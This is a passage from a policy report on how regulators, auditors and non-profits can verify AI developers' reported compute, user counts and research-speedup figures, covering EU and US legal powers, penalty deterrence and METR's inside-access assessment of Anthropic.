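| Anyone, free | Official surveys, air-quality permits, court filings | Staff time | Months for a survey, years for some court cases | Too little detail, or the wrong dates |
| Anyone who pays | App and web estimates, sharp satellite images, custom surveys, card-spending data | Subscriptions and survey fees | Days to weeks | Licences that forbid publication |
| Officials with a legal order | Cloud bills, app-store records, electricity meter readings | Lawyers and analysts | Weeks if the company cooperates, much longer if it goes to court | Customer confidentiality and privacy law |
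| People the developer lets in | Job logs, unpublished tests, internal incident records | Skilled evaluators | Months | The developer's consent |

Before a regulator subscribes to a data source, it should negotiate the right to share the seller's estimates with the developer. A regulator normally has to show a developer the evidence before fining it, and it can't do that if the seller's licence forbids sharing the estimate.

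The law may bar a cloud provider from helping, even if it wants to. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that offer computing services to the public from voluntarily giving customers' records to a government agency. With a subpoena, an agency can get basic details such as when the service began and what type it was. It may need a court order to get more.

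A legal order also overcomes most objections based on trade secrets and contracts. EU law on trade secrets allows disclosures that another law requires, and confidentiality clauses usually do the same. Privacy is a smaller problem for totals than for individual records. For example, Apple could report how many German phones opened ChatGPT in September without identifying anyone.

### What officials can demand

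The EU has the clearest power to use outside data, but only to designate services as very large. Under Article 33(4) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the Commission can base a designation on the provider's published figure, information it has requested, or "any other information available". If it relies on anything except the published figure, the provider gets 10 working days to respond. A provider can't avoid designation by refusing to publish a figure. One low figure wouldn't end an existing designation either, because the service's user count must stay under 45 million for a whole year.

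This power matters most for a chatbot that reports, say, 40 million European users. For ChatGPT, which is already designated, other articles are more useful. Article 24(3) lets the Commission ask how a company calculated its user count and demand supporting data, but not personal data. If the Commission suspects an infringement, Article 67 lets it question other businesses that may know about it, possibly including Apple and Google. Article 69 allows inspections.

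The EU AI Act is weaker on this point. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a model's developer, but not from its cloud provider. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. An official who doubts a compute figure can ask for the developer's logs, but would need the cloud provider's cooperation or another law to get the matching bill.

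California's SB 53 mostly gives the state reports and does not create a team of inspectors. The attorney general enforces the act and can subpoena records under a general power to investigate. New York's RAISE Act sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. New York's attorney general can also subpoena records when investigating persistent fraud or illegality in business.

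No general federal rule gives US officials a list of who rents large numbers of AI chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large models with potential for malicious use. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalising the rule. In September 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) still treated regulating cloud access under export rules as a future possibility. Even if finalised, the proposed rule would not have helped anyone check OpenAI or Anthropic, because itTargeted foreign customers and both companies are American.

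Export records are a poor substitute for inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knows from licences and export filings how many chips a customer has received in total, but not how many are at a site now. BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs. Only a special class of approved data centres must keep them and report twice a year.

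### From a flag to a fine

A regulator can ask a polite question on weak evidence, but needs much stronger evidence for an inspection or a fine.

| Step | What the regulator needs first | How an innocent developer clears itself |
|---|---|---|
| Query | A gap larger than the tolerance | It explains what it counted and over which dates |
| Corrected report | An error in the developer's own calculation | It restates the figure, with workings, for every affected period |
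| Demand for records | A gap that remains after the reply and appears in a second independent stream | Its records match those of its supplier or customers |
| Inspection | Records that are missing or contradict each other | It lets inspectors trace the figure back to the original logs |
| Fine | Proof of everything the law requires | Notes from the time show an honest and reasonable choice |

The second stream is the main protection for honest developers. In the earlier example of 200 reports, 10 of which state twice the true value, the first test flags about 16 reports, most of them honest. If a second independent stream must also flag a report, only four or five remain, and about nine in ten of those are false. If only two of the 200 reports were false to begin with, about six in ten of the reports flagged by both streams would be false. Either result justifies asking for records, but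 neither comes close to proving an offence.

In its first letter, the regulator should ask the developer for its method without revealing the regulator's own estimate. Otherwise, the developer may adopt that estimate, as many companies in Ecuador did. The regulator can wait to show the estimate until it proposes a fine.

The regulator should not penalize developers who correct errors promptly, because developers who expect a penalty will defend their errors. But a correction should cover related figures as well as the one in dispute, and the developer should give evidence for any figure it has changed to offset the correction.

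The regulator should demand records from the developer and its supplier on the same day, so that neither can adjust its account to fit the other's. If, for instance, the cloud provider's invoice shows 20,000 chips from March to May and the developer's copy shows 12,000, an inspector can examine that discrepancy.

Inspectors can be fooled as well. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. They allegedly shipped servers to China illegally and replaced them with non-working replicas carrying manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Inspectors should therefore check the credentials of the people they meet and make sure the equipment works.

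### Penalties for false figures

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and failing to report an incident also counts as a violation. The act does not cover inflated user numbers.

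The RAISE Act lets New York fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and false statements count as violations. Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, when a developer intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Under the DSA, the maximum is 1% of turnover for a misleading answer to an information request and 6% for breaching the act's main duties.

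Misreporting pays when

gain > chance of a fine × size of the fine

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could gain $50 million from a false report. That is slightly less than one day's revenue, so a false compute figure that brought a product launch forward by a week could be worth more. The table shows how likely a fine must be, at minimum, to remove the incentive to misreport, first if the developer keeps the $50 million and then if it must also give the money back.

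| Law | Maximum fine | Chance needed if it keeps the gain | Chance needed if it gives back the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Impossible | 98% |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | Impossible | 94% |
| DSA, misleading answer | $200 million | 25% | 20% |
| AI Act | $600 million | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| DSA, breach of main duties | $1.2 billion | 4.2% | 4.0% |

Under either state's law, the fine alone would not deter this developer even if detection were certain. Ten violations of SB 53 would cost it only $10 million. Bad publicity and lost customers may matter more, though they are hard to quantify.

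A single outside estimate flags a doubled figure about 63% of the time. If the regulator can then prove an offence in one case out of four, the chance of a fine is about 16%. The expected fine under the AI Act is about $95 million, enough to deter a developer that would gain $50 million from the exaggeration. The same estimate flags a figure inflated by half only 27% of the time, which lowers the expected fine to about $40 million. The smaller exaggeration would be profitable if it still brought in the full $50 million. These calculations assume the maximum fines, and actual fines are often much lower.

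A company that sells shares to the public faces a different kind of penalty. In early November 2026 Anthropic was planning a stock-market listing that could be the largest ever, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. This gives them a strong reason to ask for the records behind a user count before the company publishes it.

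The sums can also be much larger. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and their price fell 5% because a user figure turned out to be false, investors could claim about $1 billion. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance that listed companies should explain how they calculate such figures and disclose changes of method. Such disclosures would have answered many of the questions about ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

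But investors can sue only over figures that matter to the share price, and a count of under-age users or minor incidents may not. They must also show that they bought shares issued under that registration statement. A cautious company may also leave out a doubtful figure.

### Inside access at Anthropic

There is no outside record of some figures, such as how much AI speeds up a developer's own research, so the only way to check them is to give an outsider access to the company. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed public example of such a check.

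Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. The team amounted to two and a half full-time staff, so the work took roughly half a person-year. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR's own account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), lists data on each stage of training, the compute used, scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

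METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was only 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

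Inside access also exposed a misleading phrase. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but outsiders could not have known how close to two the estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

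Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so readers have to take much of this on trust, although METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, whereas METR had deeper access and learned more.

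A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing material could help other developers, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by 11 December in a reply of the same title, sent the same day. Byrne argues soundly that a reason not to publish trade secrets does not justify withholding them from officials who can keep them confidential. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest publishing a redacted version of an audit and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

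### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Such embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and question staff directly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident involving Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has a stake in the argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing applies to anything that happens before release.

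Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a business group dedicated to Anthropic's products. The Chinese monitoring firms described earlier became less reliable when the cities they monitored gave them other contracts, so a regulator should ask how much Accenture earns from selling Claude.

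Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Embedded evaluators could start with compute totals and incident counts, which are easier to define than claims about risk.

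A developer can also withdraw voluntary access or refuse it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute in September 2026. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed that federal law should require audits and embedded evaluators. A legal duty would also cover competitors that have offered less access.

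### Who should compare the records

A regulator can compel companies to hand over records and punish false reports, but it may lack the staff. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and reliant on outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the whole agency in fiscal year 2027, while Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend about $400 million a year on evaluation capacity. Politicians may also press a regulator to be lenient with a company they favour.

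National statistics offices already run large surveys and match confidential business records, and companies are used to giving them data. But EU and US laws generally restrict confidential statistical data to statistical uses, so an office could publish the number of people who use chatbots but could not pass one developer's confidential survey response to a prosecutor. If it did, companies might stop answering its surveys honestly.

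Accredited auditors could expand faster than a government agency and are used to handling trade secrets. But they may try to please whoever pays them, as pollution auditors in Gujarat did until researchers changed how they were chosen and paid. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation under government-approved standards. For chip exports, Avellar and Grunewald note that no accreditation system exists yet.

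Non-profits such as METR and Epoch AI have the technical skill to check developers' figures and can publish findings that embarrass a company. Several groups can also check the same public figure independently, which a single official body can't do. But they can't compel anyone to give them records, and they depend on donors and, for work that requires access inside a company, on the developer's goodwill.

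The regulator should collect the bills and app-store records, because only it can demand them and act on them. Accredited auditors, assigned at random and paid from a levy on developers, could check the logs that never leave the company. Statistics offices could supply the population surveys, and non-profits could repeat the comparison with public data and challenge the regulator if their results differ from its own.
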